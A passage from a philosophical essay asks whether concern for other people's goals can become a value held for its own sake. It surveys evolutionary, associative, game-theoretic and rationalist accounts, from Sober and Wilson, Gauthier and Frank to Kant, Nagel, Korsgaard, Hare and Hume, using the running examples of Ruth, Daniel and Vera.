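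A value can have a cause without being a means to it, but the sceptic has a better case here because Ruth's helping was once a means. A reply to the sceptic must explain how a concern can outlast the purpose it served. Natural selection could have left people with a direct concern for others because such concern helped their ancestors reproduce. A person could also learn to want for its own sake something she used to want only for its rewards, or set out to acquire a new concern because she would be better off with it.

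### Parents who care directly

Parents who looked after their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, which is why parental care is common. We can't infer from this alone what parents want. A mother who gets up at night to feed her baby is unlikely to be thinking about how many descendants she will leave, and several desires could lead her to do it.

In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson compare two kinds of mother. One is a hedonist, whose only ends are to feel pleasure and avoid pain. When she believes her child is in trouble, she feels anxious, and she helps because she believes helping will stop the anxiety. The other also dislikes feeling anxious, but she wants her child's safety as an end, so believing the child is in trouble is enough to make her help.

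The hedonist's care depends on more steps, any of which can fail. She may be too tired or too cheerful to feel anxious, or she may notice that a drink would calm her sooner. The other mother's motive doesn't depend on her mood, and her anxiety can still prompt her on a day when that motive is weak. Sober and Wilson conclude that she would be the more reliable parent, so natural selection probably favoured her. They add that the change would have been easy. A hedonist must already be able to think about whether her child is safe, since that thought sets off her anxiety, and wanting the child to be safe would take little extra energy.

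The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that the hedonist's beliefs may be more dependable than this, because some of the assumptions that guide our thinking aren't ordinary beliefs that we can lose through argument or a bad experience. For example, some psychologists think infants have a built-in expectation that solid objects won't pass through each other. If parents had a similar built-in assumption that helping their children will make them feel better, a hedonist might be just as reliable as a parent who cares about the children for their own sake.

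Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson in 2011, arguing that Stich's objections did not justify abandoning their case. In 2016 he emphasised a different advantage, that non-egoists can often decide how to help faster and with less attention. An egoistic mother, for example, also has to work out what will make her feel better. But Schulz's argument also allows for a creature that helps when it sees need, without desiring anyone's good as an end. Efficiency therefore gives us more reason to doubt that evolution made us all egoists than to think it made us altruists.

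Even if Sober and Wilson are right, they have explained concern for others' welfare, which is different from concern that others get what they want. A toddler may want to eat red berries and play by the river, and if parents had cared mainly about giving toddlers what they want, more toddlers would have died. Concern for what others want makes more evolutionary sense between adults, who usually know what is good for them and can return a favour. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016) argue in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism* that psychological altruism evolved because people generally directed it at those who contributed to their own reproductive success, such as their children, romantic partners and long-term reciprocators. Their claim is about why the concern spread, and is compatible with people now having it as an end.

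### Which preferences are stable

Economists have studied the same question by treating preferences as inherited traits. In these models, people act on their preferences, but how many offspring they have depends on their material payoffs. Preferences are evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with different preferences would do worse and die out.

*The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) uses a prisoner's dilemma to show what is at stake. The payoffs are in dollars, and the first number in each cell is yours.

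| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | −3, 3 |
| You defect | 3, −3 | 1, 1 |

Someone who cares only about their own payoff, whom economists call *Homo economicus*, always defects. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found in 2013 that a type they call *Homo moralis* can drive out *Homo economicus*. *Homo moralis* puts a weight of 1 − κ on the payoff she expects and a weight of κ on the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does.

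Suppose κ is 0.6. If she expects the other person to cooperate, cooperating scores 2 and defecting scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, so she cooperates. If she expects the other person to defect, cooperating scores 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0 and defecting scores 1, so she defects. In this game, she cooperates with cooperators if κ is above 0.5, and she lets defectors exploit her only if κ is above 0.8.

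The stable value of κ depends on how much more often than chance people interact with others of their own type, as relatives and neighbours do. If everyone met at random, κ would be 0 and *Homo moralis* would be identical to *Homo economicus*. When people tend to meet their own type, the selfish function is unstable. Clavien and Chapuisat report that the functions that add a weight for the partner's welfare are also unstable in this case.

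The result counts against the idea that natural selection must produce egoists, but it doesn't support want-regarding concern either. Clavien and Chapuisat describe the stable function as a preference for the common welfare, which people express when those around them have similar preferences. But the formula contains only the chooser's own payoffs. She considers what would happen to her if both acted alike, and she need not care whether her partner gets what he wants.

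Other functions in their survey include such a concern but limit it. In David Levine's, the weight you give a partner's payoff depends on how altruistic you believe the partner is. Suppose your own altruism is 0.5 and you count your partner's altruism as much as your own. You would then give a weight of 0.5 to someone as altruistic as you are, 0.25 to someone completely selfish, and zero to someone spiteful, with an altruism of −0.5. This is a conditional terminal value, since you care about your partner's payoff for its own sake but care less if you believe he is less altruistic.

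### Learning to want the means

Ruth's change happened during her childhood, whereas natural selection works over generations. John Stuart Mill explained such changes by association in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought power, fame and virtue could become ends, as money does for people who want it but don't intend to spend it. Someone may first be honest to avoid punishment and later find dishonesty painful in itself.

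Mill says that people who want money in this way desire it "not for the sake of an end, but as part of the end". His view need not be egoistic, even though the end is the person's own happiness, because a part of an end isn't a means to it. And by Butler's argument about appetite, Daniel's success could not make Ruth happy unless she wanted it.

The American psychologist Gordon Allport named this phenomenon the *functional autonomy* of motives in 1937. A retired sailor longs for the sea, though he first went there only to earn a living. A craftsman works carefully even when neither his pay nor his reputation depends on it. Allport compared an adult's motives to a tree that grew from a seed but no longer needs it.

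Critics complained that Allport had named the change without explaining it, and that the old rewards might still motivate people in less obvious forms, perhaps as a customer's praise that the craftsman imagines. A second problem is that behaviour can outlast its rewards simply because it is a habit. Mill also thought that we sometimes want a thing only because we are used to pursuing it.

We can tell a habit from an end by changing what the end requires, because a person with an end gives up old means when better ones appear, while someone acting from habit tends not to. Suppose Daniel hires better decorators than Ruth. If she keeps turning up with her brushes, her helping was partly a habit, or perhaps she has come to like painting. If she puts the brushes away and asks what else he needs, she wants him to get his restaurant.

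Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to help make AI safe, proposed a mechanism in 2025 he calls "sympathy reward". In his account, part of the brain learns from a person's own pleasures and pains to predict such feelings, and it makes similar predictions when she thinks about someone else in the same situation. An innate circuit turns these predictions into rewards, so it feels good to think of a friend as happy and bad to think of him as suffering. Over time, the rewards lead her to want her friend to be happy and to make plans for it.

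This resembles Mill's association of ideas, except that the reward comes from inside the brain instead of being a late bedtime. The reward need not be Ruth's goal, just as burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage in William James's steamship example. But Byrnes notes that the same mechanism can lead to indifference. Because the reward depends on what a person thinks about, she can avoid the bad feeling by ignoring those who suffer, or by ceasing to see them as people with feelings. The more readily someone does this, the more her own comfort still guides what she does.

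Byrnes's mechanism also responds to how other people seem to feel, so it would first teach Ruth to want Daniel to be *happy*. She could then notice that he is usually happy when he gets what he wants and, by the kind of association Mill describes, start to want him to get it as an end in itself. This want-regarding concern could persist even in the rare cases where he will never find out whether he got what he wanted.

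### Choosing to care

Adults can have some influence over what they care about, even though nobody chooses their genes and few people choose what they learn to love as children. In *Reasons for Altruism*, Schmidtz asks whether a person who considered only her own interests would have reason to start caring about others.

Schmidtz begins by noting that concern for oneself is fragile and needs upkeep. A person whose only goal is to survive may well ask what she is surviving for, and if she has no answer, her commitment to surviving will weaken. New concerns can disappoint her and may even compete with her health, but they give her more to live for and so give her reasons to stay healthy. The argument does not extend to someone who is struggling to survive, because she is already fully occupied and more desires would only add frustration.

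For this to work, the new concerns have to become ends. If Ruth took an interest in Daniel's restaurant but valued it only for giving her something to do, she would have another means to her old goals but nothing more to live for. She may take up the interest in order to have more to live for, but she has to come to care about the restaurant for its own sake. Elsewhere Schmidtz calls a goal like having more to live for *maieutic*, from the Greek for midwifery, because we achieve it by acquiring other goals.

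A concern can begin as a means and become an end without contradiction. Schmidtz gives the example of a man who worries about his health and tries to develop a taste for vegetables. If he succeeds, he eats them because he likes them, though he developed the taste for the sake of his health. Similarly, a person can cultivate a motive for one reason and, once she has it, act for another. Schmidtz says that whether her later acts are altruistic depends only on the second reason.

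Chess or gardening could also give a person more to live for, so the argument needs a further reason for her to care about *people*. Schmidtz points out that we want to belong to a community and to matter to it, and that we get much of what we want by being useful to others. Both points support taking an interest in what other people need. Caring about what they want may have another advantage, which Schmidtz doesn't discuss. People keep having new wants, so Ruth will not run out of things to care about. Once the restaurant is open, for example, Daniel will want a garden behind it.

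The economist Robert Frank gave a different reason for acquiring such concerns in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Suppose a good cook and a good manager could open a profitable restaurant together, but the cook could take secret payments from suppliers and the manager could steal from the till. If each expects the other to cheat whenever it is safe, they won't open the restaurant. A cook who would feel too guilty to cheat makes a better partner, provided the manager can tell that the cook would feel this way.

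Frank argued that emotions solve many problems of this kind because they make people act against their immediate interests and are hard to fake. People blush involuntarily, and few can deliberately move every muscle involved in a sincere smile. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, students talked in small groups for half an hour and then played a prisoner's dilemma with one another. They predicted who would cooperate more accurately than chance. Love helps in a similar way. Someone who would leave as soon as a better partner came along is a poor prospect, so a person can gain by being visibly unable to think about love in those terms. A person gets this advantage by having the feeling, not merely by calculating its benefits.

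### Gauthier's conditional cooperator

Gauthier's argument doesn't depend on emotions. In his lecture, he defines an egoist as anyone who tries to get as much as possible of what he values, and whose values need not be connected with anyone else's. In the game above, two egoists both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2 each. The egoist says this isn't his fault, because he made the best choice available given what the other player did.

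Gauthier replies that being an egoist affects which choices a person has. A *conditional cooperator* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If people can tell what others are like, she can cooperate with other conditional cooperators and get 2, while the egoist gets 1 from everyone who recognises him. This doesn't depend on reputation, and would hold even if people played the game only once in their lives. Gauthier (1986) calls her a *constrained maximiser*, and calls someone who always goes for the greatest gain a *straightforward maximiser*.

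She cooperates only if she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated, according to the definition in that book, which Mintoff (1993) quotes and explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*. If she thinks her partner will cooperate with probability b, her expected payoff from cooperating in this game is 2b − 3(1 − b). This must be more than 1, so b must be above 0.8.

Gauthier says that cooperators must be "reasonably capable" of identifying one another, and we can work out how capable from the payoffs. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population, p the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a cooperator mistakes an egoist for another cooperator, so that the egoist exploits her. Assume for now that in all other cases both players defect and get 1.

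When a cooperator meets another cooperator and they recognise each other, she gains 1 over this baseline. When an egoist exploits her, she loses 4. An egoist gains 2 when he exploits a cooperator. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

Cooperator: 1 + rp − 4(1 − r)q

Egoist: 1 + 2rq

The cooperator does better if rp is greater than 2rq + 4(1 − r)q. Dividing by rq gives the condition:

p/q > 4/r − 2

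| Share of cooperators (r) | p must be more than | If p is 0.9, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 times q | 30% |
| 50% | 6 times q | 15% |
| 25% | 14 times q | about 6% |

If q is zero, any chance of recognising another cooperator is enough, however rare cooperators are. For other payoffs, the condition is p/q > (t − d)/(c − d) + [(1 − r)/r] × (d − s)/(c − d), where, in Mintoff's notation, t is the payoff for exploiting someone, c for mutual cooperation, d for mutual defection and s for being the victim.

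An egoist might pretend to cooperate, hoping to gain from other people's cooperation while still exploiting them. Gauthier admits that this could sometimes work, but he thinks that others may be too good at detecting it, or that the strain of pretending may be too great. In the formula, a skilled pretender raises q. If p is 0.9 and half the population are cooperators, cooperation stops being the better strategy once pretenders succeed more than 15 per cent of the time.

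Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, also allows for one player exploiting the other by accident. Two cooperators might misread each other, for instance, so that one cooperates and the other defects. In Gauthier's game they then get −3 and 3, an average of 0, whereas each would have got 1 if both had defected. If this happens in a share m of meetings between cooperators, p − m replaces p in the condition.

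Franssen's main objection is that the argument may work only for one person joining a population whose members follow fixed rules. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, that person does better as a cooperator when r is above 4/11, or about 36 per cent, and better as an egoist when it is below. But if everyone is choosing what sort of person to be at the same time, r depends on their choices, so no one can treat it as fixed. It would then be a stable outcome for everyone to become a cooperator, but also for everyone to remain an egoist.

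Where the condition does hold, what began as a means to gain has become a commitment that no longer aims at gain. The cooperator could take 3 but settles for 2. Gauthier describes the decision to become a cooperator as an egoist's "last act as an egoist". Yet the cooperator doesn't care whether her partner gets what he wants.

If Gauthier's cooperator gave her partner's payoff a weight of 0.5, cooperating with a cooperator would be worth 2 + 1 = 3 to her, and exploiting him would be worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. She would cooperate because she preferred the result, without having to restrain herself. Any weight above 0.2 is enough in this game. In fact she gives his payoff no weight, and would still prefer the payoff of 3 she could get by exploiting him, but she has a rule against taking it.

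Koons (1994) observes in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that one could approximate such a rule by adding to a person's preferences a huge penalty for breaking it on purpose, like the million points subtracted from Ruth's total earlier. Even then, the penalty would only make her dislike breaking the rule. Suppose Daniel and the baker next door agree to take in each other's deliveries. If Daniel were Gauthier's cooperator, he would keep the agreement even on a wet morning when the baker was away and would never know. But if the baker dreamed of winning a prize for his bread, Daniel wouldn't care whether he won. In Schmidtz's terms, Daniel would respect the baker, which limits how he treats him, but would have no concern for how the baker's life is going.

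### How far the routes depend on circumstances

Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that people became kind because of details of their history and brains that other minds would probably not share. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and trust one another. But an agent could also win trust without adopting anyone else's goals, by building a record of honesty, letting others inspect its reasoning, or merging with its allies.

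Soares adds that agents that do take on others' goals may differ in how many they take on, how soon they run out of patience, and what they count as cheating. Empathy may depend on an accident of design. People seem to imagine another person's mind with the same machinery they use for their own, so imagining someone else's pain hurts a little. A mind built differently could understand another's pain and feel nothing. Soares also doubts that kindness would survive an agent's reflection on its own values, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees.

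None of this shows that Ruth lacks the concern, however unlikely her history was. As a claim about other possible minds, it is persuasive about kindness in the full human sense, but the best reply is that concern for what others want requires much less. An agent doesn't have to share Daniel's feelings to work out what he is trying to do, and any agent that deals with him has to work that out anyway. Sober and Wilson's point about parents applies here too, since an agent that can already represent another's goal needs only to want it fulfilled. Where agents can also see one another's motives, as Frank and Gauthier suppose, those that would cheat when it benefited them would lose partners.

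The reply shows that very different agents *could* come to care about others' goals. It gives less reason to expect that they would, because Gauthier's cooperator understands exactly what her partner wants and is just as good a partner without giving those wants any weight.

### When the benefits stop

If a concern arose because it was useful, it might disappear once it stops being useful. Whether it does depends partly on how it arose. Natural selection can't remove a desire from someone who already has it. People go on loving adopted children who will never pass on their adoptive parents' genes. If such love led people to have fewer descendants, it would become rarer only over many generations.

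Learned concerns are less secure. Mill's father brought him up to associate his own happiness with the good of humanity. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, realised that he would not, and fell into a long depression. In his *Autobiography* he blames the habit of analysis, which he thought wears away associations that come only from training. He recovered and continued to work for reform. An association can evidently fade when a person examines it, but his case doesn't show that most learned concerns would.

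When people choose to acquire a concern, the objection is about whether it is rational to act on it. Gauthier at first assumed that if we acquire a disposition because we reasonably believe it will make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) replied that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. For example, it could be in our interests to be disposed to carry out our threats, since other people might then give in. But suppose someone with that disposition threatens a man who ignores all threats, and carrying out the threat would ruin them both. It is hard to believe that she should carry it out because the disposition used to be useful.

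This is a serious problem for Gauthier. His cooperator still values only what she valued as an egoist, so when keeping a bargain would leave her worse off, nothing she values gives her a reason to keep it. She can say that no one would have trusted her if she had been likely to break it, but that only explains why she needed the disposition when she made the bargain, not why she should act on it now.

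Ruth's position is different if she has come to value Daniel's getting what he wants as an end. Suppose helping him no longer brings her anything, and she can take a pill that will end her concern for him. After taking it, she would choose the long trip from the earlier example over the shorter trip and the loan. But she judges the pill by her current values, which still give Daniel's wants half the weight of her own. By those values, keeping her concern and making the loan scores 11 and taking the pill scores 10, so she refuses the pill.

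If the pill came with a bonus worth another 2 to Ruth's own wants, taking it would score 12, and she would accept. So someone can trade away a terminal value, but the offer has to make up for Daniel's loss as Ruth sees it now. If she had helped him only for the late bedtimes, she would have stopped when she was old enough to choose her own bedtime.

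## Arguments that reason requires everyone to give weight to others' goals

Ruth refuses the pill because she already cares about what Daniel wants. His neighbor Vera has never cared about what anyone else wants. She is polite and keeps her bargains, and she benefits from both, but she would feel nothing if the restaurant failed before it opened. Arguments from advantage give her a reason to care only as long as caring benefits her. Several philosophers think she is making a mistake whether or not caring would benefit her, because anyone who reasons properly will give weight to other people's goals.

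If these arguments are right, concern for others' goals is a derived value, because something deeper justifies it, but it isn't a means. Vera wouldn't help Daniel in order to be rational, just as nobody believes that seven and five make twelve in order to be good at arithmetic.

### Kant on what one can will for everybody

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a man much like Vera. His life is going well, he sees others struggling, and he thinks, "What has it to do with me?" He won't take anything from them, but he won't help them either. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone follow his *maxim*, the principle he acts on, as though it were a law of nature. The argument goes like this:

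1. I may act on a maxim only if I can will that everyone act on it.
2. If everyone acted on the maxim of never helping, nobody would help me when I needed it.
3. I may well need help at some point, and I will then want it.
4. So if I will that everyone act on this maxim, I also will something that conflicts with it.
5. So I may not adopt the maxim of never helping.

Kant thinks the human race could survive in a world without help, and would do better there than in a world where people chatter about sympathy and cheat one another when they can. He objects to a conflict in what the man wills, not to the risk that his neighbours will treat him the same way. The conflict would remain even if the man were rich enough never to suffer for his attitude.

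Opponents usually reject step 4. Vera may be proud, and prefer going without help to living among people who feel obliged to give it. Or she may work out that, with her health and savings, she would gain more from a world without help than she would lose. She would certainly want somebody to pull her out if she fell into a ditch, but that doesn't prove she can't will the rule, because people often want exceptions to rules they are willing to live under.

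Even if the argument succeeds, it requires rather little of us. Kant distinguishes strict duties from wide ones. A man who borrows money on a promise he knows he won't keep breaks a strict duty, because if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so we cannot conceive of his maxim as a universal law. We can conceive of a world where nobody helps anyone, but Kant thinks we cannot rationally will it, so the duty to help is wide. It rules out a policy of never helping but leaves a good deal of latitude about whom to help, when and how much. Vera could fulfil it by giving to a lifeboat charity, even if she never helped Daniel.

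### Kant on making other people's ends one's own

A translator's note on this passage of Kant points out that the universal-law test normally does no more than rule maxims out. Helping is a special case, because everybody pursues their own happiness and wants other people's help with it. For most other duties to oneself and others, Kant relies on the idea that humanity is an end in itself. He also uses that idea to give a second argument for helping:

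1. If a moral law binds every rational being, something must have worth in itself, and not only because somebody happens to want it.
2. Every rational being has this kind of worth.
3. If I merely leave people alone, I act consistently with their worth, but only in a negative way.
4. To treat them fully as ends in themselves, I must also try to advance what they are pursuing.
5. So other people's ends must, as far as possible, be my ends too.

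Kant means permissible ends, so nobody has to adopt a burglar's. He explains step 3 in terms of other people's *happiness*, which elsewhere in the book he describes as the satisfaction of all a person's inclinations together. This ties happiness much more closely to what the person wants than Darwall's notion of welfare does, so Kant's use of the word need not limit the argument to concern for welfare. The conclusion is also about ends, and the restaurant is Daniel's end if he still chooses it after hearing his doctor's warning.

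Some opponents reject step 4. They agree that Daniel has a special worth, but conclude only that Vera should not lie to him or steal from him. Robert Nozick, for example, took from Kant the idea that we must not use people merely as means. He treated it as a limit on what we may do to people, not as a goal to promote, and Vera already respects that limit.

Others reject step 2. Korsgaard has defended it by starting from what people must think about themselves. When Vera chooses to spend an evening at the opera, she takes it to be worth her time. If nothing is worthwhile apart from the interests of rational beings, she must think that her own capacity to choose can make things worthwhile, and Daniel has the same capacity. But Vera can reply that each person's choices make things worthwhile only for that person. The argument still needs to show why the value of her own ends gives her a reason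 to care about his.

### Nagel on other people and one's future self

Thomas Nagel tried to supply that step in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Suppose Vera buys a winter coat in the July sales. She isn't cold, and she may have no feelings about next January, but she can see that she will have a reason to want a coat then. It would be arbitrary to ignore that reason merely because it isn't January yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Nagel thinks it is just as arbitrary to ignore someone's good merely because that person isn't oneself.

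His argument, in outline, is this:

1. I take my own pain to give me a reason to stop it.
2. I can also view myself impersonally, as one person among others who are equally real.
3. If I judge from my own point of view that there is a reason to stop the pain, I must be able to make the same judgement from the impersonal one.
4. The impersonal view doesn't tell me which of these people I am.
5. So the reason must be a reason for anyone to stop the pain, whoever is feeling it.

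Nagel later called a reason of this kind *agent-neutral*, meaning that it is a reason for everyone. An *agent-relative* reason is a reason only for a particular person.

In *The Reasons We Can Share*, Korsgaard (1993) explains how Nagel uses resentment to support the argument. If a stranger were tormenting Vera, she would resent it, not merely dislike it as she dislikes hail. Her resentment would include the thought that her dislike of what he is doing gives him a reason to stop. But to him she is just some person or other. So she already believes that one person's suffering can give a stranger a reason, and she can't consistently deny that Daniel's suffering gives her one.

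An egoist will reject step 3, at least as Nagel understands it. Vera can say that everyone has a reason to stop *their own* pain. This principle doesn't mention her, and she can apply it to herself from the outside by saying that that woman has a reason to stop her own pain. It doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to stop it. Nagel would answer that Vera is now dissociated from herself, because what she finds urgent from the inside is only a fact about somebody from the outside. Even if he is right, it isn't obvious that this is a failure of reason. Vera could also give up resentment and regard her tormentor as she would bad weather. Hardly anyone could do that, so the argument has force for nearly everyone, but it doesn't prove that an egoist who could do it would be irrational.

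The comparison with prudence has a weakness too. Vera will be the one wearing the coat in January, but she will never be Daniel. A defender of Nagel might reply that a twenty-year-old man who saves for retirement is saving for someone who may have little in common with him. But if the two are so different, an egoist could just as well conclude that the young man has less reason to save.

### Kilimanjaro

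If Nagel's early argument works, then whenever Daniel has a reason to pursue anything, not just relief from pain, everyone else has a reason to want him to get it. Nagel later came to think this conclusion was too strong. In a postscript to the book, he allowed that a person's own reasons might have some extra force for that person. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he decided that some of a person's reasons have no force for anyone else, partly because he worried about values "coming from every life and drowning out those that arise from our own".

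On this later view, my pain still gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. Nagel says much the same of pleasure, basic needs, freedom, self-respect and access to opportunities. But if I want to climb Kilimanjaro, or learn to play the piano, this may give me a good reason to do it without giving anybody else a reason to help. He explains the difference in terms of authority:

1. If my wanting something gives everyone a reason to promote it, then I have the authority to decide what is good from everyone's point of view.
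2. I have that authority over my own inner states and the basic conditions of my life, since nobody is better placed to judge them.
3. I don't have it over things that lie outside me.
4. So an ambition concerning such things doesn't give others a reason just because I have it.

Korsgaard illustrates step 3 with a person who wants a statue of herself to stand on the campus after her death. It seems strange that her wish alone should give everybody a reason to put it up, as if she could still control how the campus looks. The case leaves out the pleasure people usually take in getting what they want, which Nagel thinks gives everyone a reason to help. It also leaves out the special reasons friends and relatives have to support each other's projects. Ruth therefore has a reason to help with the restaurant, while Vera's only reason is that its failure would make Daniel miserable.

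After changing his mind, Nagel offers much less support for want-regarding concern. The things he still thinks give everyone a reason are mostly those that make a life go well, or that a person needs before she can pursue anything else. The line between these and ambitions is also awkward. On this view, Vera has a reason to want Daniel to be free to open a restaurant and to have a fair chance of a loan, but no reason to care whether he opens one. That is consistent, since a government might take the same attitude to its citizens, but freedom and opportunity matter to people largely because of what they want to do with them.

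### Korsgaard's reply

Korsgaard thinks Nagel has misdescribed what it is to have an ambition. Her example is an ambition that might be her own, to write a book on Kant's ethics that every ethics class will have to read. She thinks *somebody* should write a good book on the subject, and she wants to be that somebody. Only the second of these is personal, and neither she nor anyone else thinks it gives her a reason to stop a rival from finishing first. If she wanted only fame, she would want the book to be good only so that teachers would assign it. Similarly, Daniel may think the street needs a good restaurant and want to be the one who runs it. If he wanted his name over a door and didn't care about the food, Korsgaard might say, as she does about the statue, that such a desire may not give a reason even to the person who has it.

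Not every ambition is like this. Few climbers believe the mountain needed climbing, but they can usually say what is good about climbing it, such as the wide views, the struggle with the elements and the challenge of overcoming fear. People who collect stamps or barbed wire can do the same. Someone who says only "I just want to" may be inarticulate, or may no longer expect the listener to understand.

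From here Korsgaard argues for a conclusion closer to Kant's:

1. People usually have reasons for their ambitions, and could explain them to others.
2. What they pursue isn't valuable independently of people. It has value because human beings are able to take an interest in things.
3. If I respect someone's humanity, I will see her ambitions as expressions of that ability, which I share.
4. So her ambitions give me reasons, and I should help out of respect for her, not because I have inspected her ambitions and approved of them.

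She doesn't conclude that everyone must promote everyone's ambitions. In her view, everything good is good for somebody, and two people's happiness doesn't add up to a larger good that belongs to neither of them, so there is no total to maximise. Closeness often gives one person a reason to help another. If Vera walks by while Daniel's new stove is stuck in the doorway, she has a reason to help him move it.

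In a note, Korsgaard describes want-regarding concern almost exactly. If I care about you, she writes, I want your ambitions fulfilled simply because you want them fulfilled, and not only to make you happy. This is why people entrust their deathbed wishes to those who love them. I may still oppose an ambition that will make you miserable, but I would be weighing it against your happiness rather than ignoring it. She adds that people who think it can be rational to sacrifice their own happiness for what matters to them are likely to respect the same choice in a friend. Ruth can therefore take the doctor's warning seriously and still give weight to the restaurant.

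In another note, Korsgaard distinguishes four ways of sharing an end. Ruth might agree to promote the restaurant because it is Daniel's end. She might trust that running a restaurant is interesting because it interests him. She might come to see for herself why it is interesting, or she might end up wanting to run one too. The first way can be patronising ("oh, well, you like it"), and Korsgaard thinks that someone who stops there has only an imperfect form of the right attitude. This partly answers the earlier worry that Ruth must choose between wanting Daniel to have a restaurant and wanting one herself, because she can understand what he sees in it without coming to want one.

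Vera objects to step 4. She could listen to Daniel talk about slow-cooked lamb, understand perfectly why he loves it, and still see no reason to help. The fact that she could share his reason doesn't show that she does. Korsgaard also concedes that her argument is incomplete, because she explains what follows if I recognise another as a person, but not why I must.

Korsgaard does return to resentment. Someone I am using as a mere tool can ask how I would like it, and since I could not consent to such treatment, I must either stop or give up my own claim against it. She adds that we resent people in much the same way when they are indifferent to our plight. But a plight is different from an ambition. A climber with a broken leg would resent hikers who walked past her, but she would hardly resent them for not caring whether she reached the top. This looks like Nagel's distinction again, though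 it may be a matter of degree, since she might well resent a hiker on the summit who could have given her a hand up the last ledge and didn't bother.

### Hare on standing in another's place

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought he could avoid relying on respect or resentment. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that the meaning of moral words, together with full knowledge of what other people want, leads to preference utilitarianism. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, illustrates the argument with a teacher who would like to cycle to work on a fine day. Two students are waiting for him and would like him to drive, because that is faster. His preference for cycling has a strength of 4, and theirs against it have strengths of 3 and 2. The argument runs:

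1. If I say that I ought to do something, I prescribe it for every exactly similar situation, including those in which I am in someone else's position, with that person's character and wants.
2. If I fully know what you want, I will have an equally strong preference about what should happen to me if I were in your position.
3. So once I have fully imagined everyone's position, I have a preference corresponding to each of theirs.
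4. I should settle the conflict between these preferences as I would settle any conflict between my own, by their strength.
5. So I ought to do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together.

The teacher ends up with 4 in favour of cycling and 5 against, so he ought to drive.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which Allan Gibbard identified in 1988 and named the *Principle of Conditional Reflection*. Stated separately, it no longer looks like a harmless point about what it takes to understand somebody. Hare thought it was true because of what "I" means. He said that if I think of the person in the imagined case as *me*, I already care about what that person wants. But Rabinowicz objects that I might know I would enjoy hurting people if I were a sadist, without now wanting my sadistic self to get his way. He suggests that the principle may need qualifying, and that it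 may be a requirement on ideally self-confident agents rather than a truth about concepts. Vera could raise the same objection. She can imagine wanting a restaurant as badly as Daniel does and hope that, if she ever became such a person, somebody would talk her out of it.

G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson found a gap at step 4. The teacher wants to cycle in his actual situation, and wants not to cycle in the two imagined situations where he is one of the students. If he cycles today, he satisfies the first preference without frustrating the other two, because he isn't in fact a student. Hare replies that a moral judgement must be the same for all three situations, so the teacher must try extending one of his preferences to the others. This gives the utilitarian answer when there is only one student, but not when there are two, because the teacher's preference of strength 4 is compared separately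 with the 3 and the 2 and outweighs each, even though together they outweigh it.

Persson proposed that the teacher pretend not to know which of the three people he is, and treat the possibilities as equally likely. Hare didn't want moral reasoning to depend on pretence. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg suggested instead that the teacher look for the single preference that departs least from the three he has. If he measures departure as ordinary distance in space, the answer is their average, −1/3, and he drives. But the result depends on how he measures departure. For preferences of 6, 0 and −3, the average is 1, but if he adds up the differences, the closest single value is 0. Rabinowicz credits Daniel Elstein with another repair, in which the teacher turns each preference into a general but defeasible "ought" before weighing them. All three then apply in every situation, and the total is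 −1 each time.

Elstein's repair seems the best of these, but it doesn't repair step 2. Vera can also avoid step 1 by never saying that she ought to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* says posterity is "unlikely to ratify the logical validity of his theory". If the argument worked, it would support concern for what people want more directly than Kant's or Nagel's arguments, because it is about preferences from the start. It would also give Daniel's wants no more weight in Ruth's moral judgements than a stranger's equally strong wants.

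### The Humean denial

Vera has found a step to reject in every argument so far, and followers of Hume think she always will. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that reason alone can't move anyone to act. He said that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. The argument against derivations like Kant's is short:

1. Reasoning can correct my beliefs and show me how to get what I care about, but it can't make me care about something unconnected with anything I care about already.
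2. Someone could have all the relevant true beliefs and care about nobody else's goals.
3. So no argument can show that this person is being irrational.

Nagel rejects step 1, and the winter coat is his best evidence. Vera does want the coat, but she wants it because she sees that she will need it. Nagel calls this a *motivated* desire, one that a reason explains, in contrast to a desire like hunger that simply comes over us. If recognising a reason can produce a desire in that case, it could do so in Daniel's. A Humean will say that Vera buys the coat because she has a standing concern for her own future. Nagel's reply is that we have no ground for adding this concern except that she buys the coat, and that if "desire" means whatever moves a person, it is trivial that a desire moved her. This is a fair reply to the claim that action always needs a prior desire. It doesn't establish that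 recognising *Daniel's* reasons must move her, and Vera is an example of someone whom it doesn't move. (Some philosophers hope that fully coherent agents would all come to want the same things, but that is a further claim.)

Humeans also think that concern for others needs no derivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition, running from Hume and Adam Smith, which holds that we respond naturally to other people's joys and troubles and should not look for a reason to. Similarly, a man whose wife has died doesn't need a proof that he ought to grieve, and if he asked for one we would think something had already gone wrong. Nor does anybody ask Vera to prove that she should care about her own evenings at the opera, and it isn't clear why concern for others should need a proof if concern for oneself doesn't.

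The drawback of this view is that a Humean can call Vera cold, and can add that her coldness is a fault because Daniel's disappointment calls for some response, but can't tell her that she has contradicted herself. That may be the right result, because it isn't obvious that someone who fails to care about a person she should have cared about must also have made some other error.

### Caring about the goal or about being reasonable

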